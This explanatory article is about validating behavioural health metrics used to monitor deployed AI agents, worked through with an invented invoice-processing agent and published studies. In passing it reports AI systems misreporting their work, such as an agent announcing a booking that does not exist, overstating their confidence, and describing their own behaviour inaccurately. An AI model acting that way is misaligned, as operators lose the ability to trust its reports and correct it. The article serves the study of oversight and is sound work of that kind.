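# Measuring whether a monitored AI agent's judgement has degraded: how behavioural health metrics are validated

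## Behavioural health metrics and the claim they make

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. For example, it might query a database, read the result and choose its next action. The model works inside ordinary software, called a harness, which feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. An agent's trajectory is the full step-by-step record of what it saw, wrote and did in one run. The trajectory is separate from the outcome, since a flight-booking agent can end its trajectory by announcing a booking when the database holds no reservation.

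The operator of a deployed agent usually wants to keep checking that it still works. One way is to compute numbers from the agent's trajectories, such as how often it repeats itself, which tools it uses, how long it reasons and how confident it claims to be. Such a number is a behavioural health metric when the operator reads it as a sign of how well the agent is making decisions.

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to process invoices. For each invoice, the agent looks up the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's bank details, then approves the invoice, rejects it or escalates it to a clerk. Every week the operator averages four signals, each scaled so that 1 is healthy.

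| Part of the score (invented figures) | Start | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from repetition | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Closeness to past behaviour | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Economy of effort | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Stated confidence | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Health score (average) | 0.90 | 0.78 |

During those six weeks, invoices clear on time, the tools return no unusual errors and suppliers complain about as often as before. But the agent's health metric is falling, and the operator has to decide whether the agent now makes worse decisions.

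### Why operators rely on indirect signals

In most live work, nobody knows the correct decisions, so the agent's decisions can't be checked against them. If the invoice agent rejects a good invoice, the supplier will probably complain within the month, but a duplicate it approves may not be found until the annual audit, if ever. Even a careful count of complaints is therefore a skewed measure of decision quality, which is how good the agent's choices are, given its task and the information it had when it chose.

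For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 such systems. Coding agents were a rare case in which compilers and test suites gave quick feedback. Feedback on insurance agents came through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a curated set of tasks with expected answers. Only 31 survey respondents described their evaluation methods, and 74% of them relied on people to check outputs. The 27 AI product companies surveyed for *AlphaEval* (2026) had similar difficulty evaluating their products. Of these, 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria.

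Machine learning had this difficulty before agents did. The known right answer for a case is called its label, and *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020) describes a common workaround when labels are scarce, which is to compute a metric from the inputs and predictions alone and use it as a proxy for performance. One engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) complained that "Feedback is always delayed by at least 2 weeks," and another described a two-to-three-year effort to build a pipeline for labelling live data by hand. Substitute labels can help. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) discusses a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports so that hospitals can check an imaging AI against them, but warns that the extraction may itself be wrong.

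Behavioural signals avoid all of this because they are available from every run and don't require a known right answer. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends collecting two to four weeks of reasoning iterations, tool choices, escalation rates and confidence scores, treating them as the agent's baseline, and flagging departures from it. The guidance says subtle drift first appears in behavioural metrics, but offers no measurement to support this. (Drift is any lasting change in behaviour, whether for worse, for better or neither.) It also recommends rolling baselines, updated weekly for agents under active development, because a frozen baseline eventually flags every day as abnormal. Rolling baselines are sensible, but they can hide a slow decline. The invoice agent's score fell by 0.12 in six weeks, an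 average of 0.02 a week, and an operator who compares each week only with the one before may never see anything worth investigating.

### What the signals count

Repetition has the crispest definitions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report on tests by AI safety institutes and other government-mandated offices from several countries. In the cybersecurity part, two anonymised models, E and F, tried to find hidden strings in puzzle environments. A run showed repetitive action if the agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. It showed stagnant reasoning if the Jaccard similarity of two consecutive reasoning steps exceeded 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements two sets share, divided by the number of elements in either:

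$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the invoice agent writes "check line 3 of invoice 4471 against the purchase order" and then "check line 4 of invoice 4471 against the purchase order". Each step has ten distinct words, and the two share nine out of eleven in total, so their similarity is 9/11, or about 0.82. The rule flags stagnation, although the agent is working down the invoice as it should. If the second step had instead been "compare the third invoice line with what purchasing ordered", it would have restated the first step's plan but shared only "the", "invoice" and "line" out of sixteen distinct words. The similarity would be about 0.19, and the rule would not flag it. The measure compares wording, and whether wording tracks progress depends on how formulaic the agent's prose is.

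The repetition rule also counts something different from what people take it to mean. Seah and colleagues treat three identical calls as a persistent logic loop. That will often be right, but an agent that polls a slow payment system three times also makes three identical calls. Operators should be cautious about choosing between models by how much they repeat themselves, because in the same study Model E repeated itself more than Model F but tended to succeed more often. Model E showed repetitive action in 28.9% of its runs and stagnant reasoning in 55.3%, against 12.4% and 3.6% for Model F. On the easier of the two puzzle sets, its average success rate in the standard setup was about 0.68, against 0.57 for Model F.

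*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduces each action to a normalised signature, so that near-identical actions match, and counts repeated or alternating signatures as loops. It also tracks whether each step brings in a new source or fact. The paper explicitly treats these signals as indicators of stagnation, not judgements of correctness, and some of the runs that triggered warnings recovered.

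A second family measures distance from a past baseline. *Agent Drift* (2026) feeds several such distances into its Agent Stability Index: a chi-squared statistic on how often the agent calls each tool, the Levenshtein distance between sequences of tool calls (the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the parameter values it passes to each tool. A symmetric relative of the last is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Qualixar OS* (2026) writes, for a reference distribution $P_0$ and a current one $P_t$, as

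$$JSD(P_0 \| P_t) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P_0 \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P_t \| M), \quad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + P_t)$$

Here $D_{KL}(P \| M)$ is the sum of $p \log(p/m)$ over the categories. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no categories in common. If the invoice agent used to split its calls evenly between the ledger and the purchase orders, and now sends three quarters to the ledger, the divergence is about 0.05.

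A distance of 0.05 is hard to interpret on its own. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026), which uses the same type of distance to compare live traffic with test data, makes this point about raw distances in general. Its remedy is to shuffle one distribution across the categories many times, measure the distance that chance alone produces, and report how much the real distance improves on that. This makes the size of a distance easier to judge, but it doesn't show whether the agent's behaviour has become better or worse. A distance has no sign, so it can increase both when an agent starts skipping purchase orders and when it starts double-checking bank details.

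Effort metrics are simpler. They count tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), steps, tool calls or elapsed time. Failed runs in the joint exercise averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. The association was much weaker in the 165 question-answering runs that Li and colleagues analysed, where the correlation with ending in no usable answer was 0.27 for tokens and 0.18 for tool calls. "Usable" meant only that the system's coordinating agent had marked its own final answer as usable. When a grader model compared 30 of the usable answers with reference answers, it judged 12 correct, so low effort and a usable answer do not show that the answer is right.

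Agents also differ in how they fail. On the harder puzzle set, Model E hit its token limit in about 81% of failed attempts, while Model F tended to give up early and hit its limit in 19%. A token threshold tuned on one model would therefore give misleading results for the other.

The last family of metrics is self-reported confidence, an agent's estimate of the probability of success, which an operator can request before, during or after a run. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 100 software-repair tasks, using a second agent built on the same model to supply the estimate. After reviewing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, compared with a true success rate of 35%. The average estimate was 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with a true rate of 22%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 27%.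 *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 single-step Python tasks before trying them, and every model tested was also overconfident.

To be useful as a monitoring signal, confidence must be lower on the runs that fail. A constant bias would not ruin the signal, since the operator could subtract it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a metric ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For the after-the-fact estimates, Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, with wide uncertainty. In the mid-run estimates, confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell on successes and failures alike, and Claude's drop was slightly larger on the successes.

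### What NIST reports about detecting degradation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. This overview of the field draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Under the heading of whether a system continues to work as intended, it lists "detecting performance degradation and drift" as a barrier, meaning a known obstacle to rigorous monitoring. The short entry cites research on the difficulty of detecting changes in the data and notes that workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, but it gives no method for doing so.

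Much of the difficulty comes from problems listed in the neighbouring entries. One is the lack of ground truth: Rao and colleagues quote earlier research that labels after deployment are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Another is the lack of established baselines and of thresholds for deviation from them, which makes it hard to follow guidance that tells operators to flag such deviations. In announcing the report, NIST (2026) also listed how often to monitor and how to balance automated with human-validated monitoring as open questions. All of this is expert opinion and literature review, and nobody at the workshops tested a metric. It is still decent evidence that practitioners had no agreed procedure for detecting degradation, and the report describes validated methods as nascent.

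### From a lower score to worse judgement

The operator of the invoice agent sees the score of 0.78 and concludes that the agent's judgement has degraded, meaning that the quality of its decisions on comparable tasks has fallen relative to a stated earlier reference. Drawing that conclusion from the score requires four premises, any of which can be false while the other three are true.

1. The score is recorded reliably. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed systems among the barriers to monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that logging every step of a large deployment becomes impractically expensive, and advise companies to log selectively. That may be good advice on cost, but a rule about three consecutive identical calls needs an unbroken record. Drop one call in three from the log and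 some loops vanish; change the harness so that it logs automatic retries as separate calls, and loops appear that the agent had no part in.

2. The score's movement reflects judgement, and not the tasks, the environment or the agent's style. In the joint exercise an automated scan labelled runs as repetitive much more often on hard tasks than on easy ones. A keyword search found signs of environment faults, such as timeouts and unavailable services, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, and one task description named a file that did not exist. The invoice agent's six weeks might include a quarter-end with more disputed invoices, a slower supplier database, or a model update that made its reasoning wordier. Nearly half of the fall in its score comes from the part that measures distance from past behaviour, and each of those changes could move that part.

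3. The link between score and judgement is strong enough in this agent to act on. A real correlation may still be too loose to justify pausing an agent and putting clerks back on its invoices. Much depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of healthy runs or periods that the metric flags. At 5% a week, a company with 40 healthy agents investigates two of them every week for nothing. The link also has to hold in the agent at hand, and Models E and F are a reminder that a pattern found in one model may not carry over to the next.

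4. The link survives the metric's use. Workshop participants raised Goodhart's law with NIST, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Suppose the invoice agent's developers adjust its instructions until the score is back at 0.90. They may have restored its judgement. They may also have taught it to stop re-reading purchase orders, including the ones it needed to read twice.

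## Declining judgement and mere change in behaviour

Suppose the invoice agent checks an invoice against the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's bank details, finds that they all agree, and approves it. A month later the company discovers that a warehouse employee forged the delivery note. The company has lost money, but the agent decided well, because nothing it could have looked up pointed to fraud. The next day the agent approves another invoice without opening the purchase order, and the invoice happens to be genuine. That decision was careless, although the company lost no money. To assess decision quality, an operator has to consider what the agent knew when it chose, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision was good.

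Under this definition, an agent could open fewer documents and still appear to judge well, because its approvals might look reasonable given how little it knew. Choosing what to look up should therefore count as one of the agent's decisions. The agent that skipped the purchase order made its mistake when it chose not to open it, before it approved anything.

Outcomes are still evidence of judgement, because luck tends to even out over many invoices. But they can mislead for a long time when bad invoices are rare. If 97% of invoices are genuine, an agent that approves all of them without checking them is right 97% of the time.

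Decision quality also differs from reliability, which means delivering the same quality every time. Imagine two agents that each process the same 100 invoices ten times and get 90% of the decisions right. One gets the same ten invoices wrong on every pass. The other gets each invoice right nine times out of ten, and nobody can predict which pass will fail. Their average decision quality is the same, but the first agent is easier to manage because a clerk can take over the kind of invoice it always gets wrong. Consistency isn't worth much on its own, though, since an agent that approves everything is also perfectly consistent.

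### Comparing like with like

Degradation has to be measured on comparable tasks, because an agent's overall accuracy depends on which tasks it receives as well as on how well it decides. If $h$ is the share of hard invoices, and the agent decides a fraction $a_E$ of the easy ones and $a_H$ of the hard ones correctly, its overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-h)\,a_E + h\,a_H$$

Say the invoice agent is right on 95% of easy invoices and 70% of hard ones. When 20% of invoices are hard, its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70, or 90%. At quarter-end the share of hard invoices rises to 50%, and overall accuracy falls to 82.5%. The agent's accuracy on each kind of invoice is unchanged, so its judgement has not degraded.

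The same effect can hide a real decline. In the quiet month below, the agent is less accurate on both easy and hard invoices, but its overall accuracy goes up because hardly any hard invoices arrive.

| Invented figures | Hard invoices | Right on easy | Right on hard | Overall accuracy | Accuracy at the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference month | 20% | 95% | 70% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
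| Quarter-end | 50% | 95% | 70% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Quiet month | 5% | 93% | 65% | 91.6% | 87.4% |

The last column applies the reference month's mix to every month, and gives the right answer in all three. This correction works only if the operator defines "hard" by features of the invoice, such as the number of lines or a missing document. If "hard" means "the agent escalated it", an agent that becomes careless and escalates less will shrink the hard group. The correction also misses any change inside a group, such as the hard invoices getting harder.

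A changed environment can look like decline too. Suppose the supplier database starts returning last year's bank details, and the agent rejects good invoices because the details don't match. The agent is deciding sensibly on bad information. But if the database times out and the agent approves invoices it would once have escalated, its judgement is worse, even though the database caused the difficulty. One way to tell a changed environment from worse judgement is to replay old invoices with the database responses recorded at the time. If the agent decides them as well as it used to, the environment is the likelier cause.

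The person or model grading the decisions may also have changed. If so, the new grader should regrade a sample of the old decisions.

Measured accuracy also varies by chance. If a clerk checks 200 random decisions a month and the agent's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/200}$, or about 2.1 percentage points. Measured accuracy will be between roughly 86% and 94% in 19 months out of 20, so a drop from 91% to 88% is little evidence that the agent's judgement has declined.

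Finally, the agent may have a new style that is just as good. It might write one line of reasoning where it used to write three paragraphs, and still reach the same decisions for the same reasons. Behavioural health metrics are most likely to misclassify this kind of change, drift without degradation, because much of what they pick up is style.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

These distinctions matter in a well-known dispute about OpenAI's GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI kept both versions of each model available, so the researchers could ask them the same questions and mark the answers in the same way. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2% (Confino, 2023, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT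 went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*).

The correct answer to all 500 of those questions was yes, so a model could score close to 100% by always answering "prime" and close to 0% by always answering "composite", as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. They concluded that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite, which they took to be a change in the models' guesses rather than their ability.

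Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the October 2023 version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%, which is barely better than giving the same answer every time. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7%, but its two components add up to 98.7%). It was right on 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes.

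The March version's 84% is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Someone who looked only at the last digit, rejected those numbers and called all the rest prime would also score about 84%. The published transcripts partly fit this explanation. The March version correctly rejected 16,450 and 9,175, but it wrongly claimed that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

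Narayanan and Kapoor had removed such shortcuts by using only composites with no factor below 30. About 95% of the composites in the range do have a factor below 30, so their test was much harder, and they judged all four models equally bad at it. The two results are compatible because the March version did better on ordinary numbers but, like the other version, could not do the hard ones.

The mix of tasks also matters here. The March version's accuracy of 84% overall and 98% on primes implies about 70% on composites. But only 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. On numbers drawn at random from that range, the March version would have scored about 73% and the June version about 89%, so the reported decline would have appeared as an improvement. That is no reason to prefer the June version, since its answers barely depended on the number. Like the agent that approves every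 invoice, an agent can score well on a lopsided mix of tasks without exercising any judgement.

A second mathematical task, which Chen and colleagues added later, is harder to explain as a mere change in behaviour. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 500 times how many happy numbers lie in a short interval, and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 83.6% for the March version to 35.2% for the June version. The June version answered "one" most of the time, so 35.2% is a fair estimate of what guessing would score, and the March version was clearly doing more than guessing.

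When Chen and colleagues asked the same questions without the instruction to think step by step, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% in March to 32.0% in June. GPT-4 had become no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out its working when asked to, and its average answer had shrunk from 2,164 characters to 10.

This result fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's main distinction between a model's capability, which is what it can do, and its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a given prompt. They argue that models acquire capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, and that the cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning that follows can bring those capabilities out or suppress them. In a talk on 4 October 2023, they still reported "no evidence of capability degradation" and said that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability.

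Narayanan and Kapoor are right about capability, but an operator is concerned with the whole agent, which in the invoice example is a model, a harness and a set of instructions. If an update makes the model stop working through the documents, the company pays the wrong suppliers, even if a reworded prompt would have prevented this. That is degradation, although the operator can probably fix it by changing the prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a change in behaviour and a loss of capability can affect users in very similar ways.

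The study's apparent decline in coding ability disappeared once the code was checked for correctness. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and asked for code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had wrapped its code in quotation marks meant for display, so the automatic judge couldn't run it. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the first version of the study for not checking whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for March. Chance may account for some of this nine-problem gain, but it isn't a sign of decline. The formatting error still matters for software that expects only code.

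The study also shows that a single behavioural signal can be a very poor way to tell drift from degradation. Chen and colleagues recorded the length of the models' output, which an operator might well track as a health metric.

| Task and model | Length of output, March to June 2023 | Correct answers, March to June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, GPT-4 | 638 to 4 characters | 84.0% to 51.1% |
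| Happy numbers, GPT-4 | 2,164 to 10 characters | 83.6% to 35.2% |
| Prime numbers, GPT-3.5 | 22% longer | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Questions needing several sources, GPT-4 | Shorter | 1.2% to 37.8% |
| Questions needing several sources, GPT-3.5 | 30% longer | Down almost 9 points |
| Code with extra text removed, GPT-4 | 20% longer | 52% to 70% |

Output became shorter both on the two mathematical tasks, where performance collapsed, and on the questions that needed several sources, where it improved greatly. That improvement is partly an artefact of the software around the model. GPT-4 was running inside an agent built with the LangChain framework, which expected replies in a set format. In one March example, the model found the right answer but gave it in the wrong format, so the software returned an error.

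Counting changed answers has the same weakness. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June, but its accuracy fell by only about four points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, so some of the changes must have been corrections or swaps of one wrong answer for another. The count can at least be checked against chance by running the same version twice. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, but only 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Its answers had really drifted, but because they were opinions, they had not become more or less correct.

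### A definition of agent senescence

Some definitions of decline would count an agent that hasn't changed at all. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe RiskGate, a system that blocks an agent's actions when it estimates that the risk is too high. They define "agent senescence" as an interval over which the distance from the agent's behavioural state to the boundary of its viable operating region is "monotonically non-increasing". In symbols, with $\theta(t)$ for the state and $\partial V$ for the boundary,

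$$d(\theta(t_2), \partial V) \le d(\theta(t_1), \partial V) \quad \text{whenever } t_1 < t_2$$

An agent that never changes is senescent by this definition, because a constant distance never increases. An agent in obvious decline may not be senescent, because a single small recovery disqualifies it. Suppose the invoice agent's weekly health scores are 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.87, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.78 (invented figures), and treat the score as the distance. The agent is not senescent over the six weeks, because its score rose from 0.86 to 0.87.

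It would be unfair to press this too hard, because RiskGate's forecasting doesn't rely on the definition. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values of a "viability index", which runs from −1 to +1, and predicts trouble only if the line slopes downwards. With slope $b$, the predicted time until the index reaches zero is

$$t^* = -\frac{VI(t_{\text{now}})}{b}$$

An index at 0.6 that is falling by 0.017 a second should reach zero in about 35 seconds, but a steady index at 0.6 provides no basis for such a prediction. The same method works for the invoice agent despite its brief recovery. A line fitted to its seven scores falls by about 0.02 a week, so if the operator's floor is 0.70, the agent should reach it in about four weeks. Marín and Chaudhary could fix their definition by requiring a downward trend over a stated period.

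What the index measures is a bigger problem. Half of its weight goes to a term that compares the agent's divergence from its past behaviour, $KL$, with the largest divergence allowed, $\tau$:

$$d = \frac{\tau - KL}{\tau}$$

RiskGate computes $d$ separately for transaction outcomes and tool calls, and uses the smaller value. Like other measures based on distance from past behaviour, $d$ doesn't distinguish more careful checking from less, so either can move the agent towards the boundary. Tightening the limit also lowers $d$, even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. With a divergence of 0.05 and a limit of 0.10, $d$ is 0.5. If RiskGate tightens the limit to 0.06, which it can do automatically, $d$ falls to about 0.17. Senescence in this sense depends on both drift and threshold settings, and an operator would need separate evidence to call it a decline in judgement. Marín and Chaudhary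 leave quantitative testing to later work.

### Baselines that absorb a slow decline

The definition of degradation asks for a stated earlier reference, and a baseline that updates itself doesn't provide one. Suppose the operator compares each week's health score with the average of the previous four weeks, and investigates any shortfall of 0.10 or more. The score falls by 0.02 every week. The previous four scores were therefore higher by 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, and the shortfall is 0.05. It will be 0.05 next week as well. After 20 weeks the score has dropped by 0.40 and the alarm has never gone off. In general, if the score falls by $r$ a week and the baseline averages the last $n$ weeks, the shortfall stays at

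$$\frac{r(n+1)}{2}$$

Against the fixed starting score of 0.90, the same alarm would have gone off in the fifth week.

However, a fixed reference goes out of date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and finds that agents weaken the assumptions behind them, including the assumption that the system under test stays the same. An agent that keeps a memory between runs changes from one week to the next even if nobody updates it, so old test results become less useful with no obvious event to show when. The paper lists re-baselining among the tasks that continue after deployment, and proposes defining the conditions under which evidence expires.

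Both concerns are legitimate, and an operator can address them by keeping a rolling baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed baseline to catch slow ones. When the fixed baseline needs replacing, say because the company has a new supplier database, the operator should first measure how far the agent has moved from the old baseline on the same tasks, and add the change to a running total. If the operator accepts a two-point loss at each of three replacements, the running total will show a loss of six points.

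This requires keeping the old tasks, the recorded tool responses and the grading rules, and ideally a working copy of the old agent. Chen and colleagues could compare March with June only because OpenAI had preserved both versions, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained that it maintained such snapshots for just a few months. Operators have little research to guide them. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) grouped 262 papers on agent validation by topic and counted 105 on behavioural evaluation but only 14 on temporal validity, which covers how agents drift as their memory, software and workflows change. A single reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure how much people have written, which may differ from how much they know.

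### Judging the path as well as the result

Checking only an agent's final answers will miss part of its decision quality if that quality depends on what the agent looked up and how it used what it found. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) makes this case for AI agents in general. It gives the example of two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A client who looks only at the discount can't tell them apart, and will be surprised when the supplier refuses to deal again with the one who made threats. The paper also cites robotics research in which a controller that could only switch fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks. The benchmark scores don't reflect the damage such control can cause on a physical robot.

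Mirto and colleagues reach a similar position from software testing. An agent's failures often come from interactions among its planning, memory and tools, so evidence about each component, or about the final output alone, misses many of them. They want evidence that covers whole trajectories.

A different path need not be a worse one. Mirto and colleagues accept that the same starting point can lead an agent along different trajectories, so testers have to work out which variation is acceptable rather than require an exact repeat. Cherep and colleagues give another example from robotics, in which a simple walking controller that ignored its sensors was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers did much worse and the simple one kept working. Someone grading the path would probably have marked the simple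 controller down for ignoring its sensors.

The reasoning steps a model writes out can also look better than they are. Asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 listed every prime it needed to try, up to 139, then declared that none of them divides the number. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the logic mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor read the same passage and concluded that the model had only pretended to do the divisions. They would have accepted written remainders for each prime as clear evidence of reasoning, but they concede that there is a grey area between that and pretending.

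Changing the task might settle disagreements like this one, which reading more trajectories won't. Suppose the invoice agent stops opening delivery notes for suppliers it has dealt with many times. That could be carelessness or a sensible saving of effort. The operator can test the agent on invoices from familiar suppliers who delivered less than they billed for. If the agent catches the shortfall some other way, perhaps from the stock records, it has found a different method that works as well. If it misses the shortfall, the new method is worse at catching short deliveries, even if every live invoice so far has been fine. The operator then has to decide how much that matters, given how often familiar suppliers deliver short and how much effort checking takes.

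## What makes such a metric valid

Testing the invoice agent on short deliveries would settle whether one new habit does harm, but the operator wants good grounds for reading any fall in the health score as a fall in judgement. Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly either. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to handle it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Researchers start from a theory of the quality, predict what should raise it, lower it or go along with it, and check the test scores against those predictions. A prediction may fail because the test is bad, the theory is wrong or the experiment is flawed, so validation takes many results and is never quite finished.

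Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the quality it is named for. A valid health score should be lower in weeks when the agent makes duplicate payments, and should hardly move when the company only renames its folders. It should also agree with the grades a careful clerk gives the same decisions. A metric can pass some of these checks and fail others.

### Reliability and coverage

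A metric is reliable if it gives about the same result when nothing relevant has changed. The operator can check this by splitting each week's invoices at random into two halves and computing the health score for each half. Suppose the two sets of scores correlate at 0.60 over many weeks (this figure is invented, like all the others for the invoice agent). A full week has twice as much data as a half, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that:

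$$\frac{2 \times 0.60}{1 + 0.60} = 0.75$$

Poor reliability hides real relationships. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of two measures, and $\rho$ is the correlation they would have without measurement error, the correlation to expect in the data is

$$r = \rho\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Suppose the clerk's weekly grades have a reliability of 0.50 because she has time for only a few invoices. Even if the underlying relationship between score and judgement were perfect, the observed correlation would be about 0.61. An observed correlation of 0.40 therefore looks respectable, though it would look poor if the maximum were 1.

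A metric can be highly reliable without being valid. Software can count the words in the agent's notes without error, but the count may be unrelated to whether the agent pays the right suppliers.

Content validity is the degree to which a metric covers the important parts of the quality it is meant to measure. To judge an invoice, the agent has to choose which documents to open, notice discrepancies, decide how serious they are and recognise when to ask a clerk. None of the health score's four parts (repetition, closeness to past behaviour, effort and stated confidence) measures whether the agent notices discrepancies. An agent that opened the same three documents every time, ignored what was in them and confidently approved the invoice would get an excellent score. The operator could partly fill this gap by using the logs to count how often the agent approves an invoice whose total differs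 from the purchase order.

### Agreement with other measures

Different methods of measuring the same quality should give results that agree (convergent validity), and a measure should not agree too closely with measures of something else (discriminant validity). Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the two concepts in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They recommended measuring several qualities, each by several methods, because sharing a method can by itself make two measures correlate.

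Suppose the health score correlates at 0.30 with the clerk's rating of the agent's judgement and at 0.65 with the brevity of the agent's notes. Software computes both the score and the brevity from the same logs, while the clerk's rating comes from a different method. The most likely explanation is that the score mostly measures how briefly the agent writes. An operator who had calculated only the first correlation might have taken it as modest support for the score.

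Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, ran this kind of check on language models' self-reports. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about tendencies such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. He built five scales from the answers. All were highly reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. He also collected 2,500 responses from the models to ordinary requests. Three LLM judges (language models that grade another model's work) rated all of these responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

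People and LLM judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because Contreras estimated that it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The clearest case is guardedness, which means how cautious a model is. It had the most reliable human ratings of the five scales, yet the self-reports correlated with them at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

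Only verbosity came close to converging, at 0.40, and that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 25 models. When Contreras tried to measure the same tendency with the questionnaire's plain statements and its multiple-choice scenarios, the two formats produced unrelated rankings of the models.

He also found that the result can depend on whether self-reports are compared with ratings from LLM judges or from people. On a scale for how responsive and engaged a model is, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The evidence for this difference is a single test with a p-value of 0.04, so it is suggestive at best. But an operator who checks the invoice agent's stated confidence only against an LLM judge could miss a bias that the agent and the judge share and the clerks don't.

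The study shows that a measure can be almost perfectly reliable and still fail to track behaviour. However, it compares different models on chat requests, and doesn't directly measure how one agent's confidence changes from week to week.

### Prediction and added value

The operator most needs to know whether the health score predicts a criterion, meaning a more direct measure of decision quality such as the clerk's grades. If the operator chose the score's four parts because those parts tracked the clerk's grades over the past 20 weeks, the operator can't also use those weeks to validate the score. The operator should settle on the formula and the alarm threshold first, then test them on later weeks.

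The prediction also has to hold within one agent over time. Agents that repeat themselves a lot might make worse decisions than other agents, even if no agent's decisions get worse in weeks when it repeats itself more. So a correlation across a company's 40 agents could come entirely from lasting differences between them.

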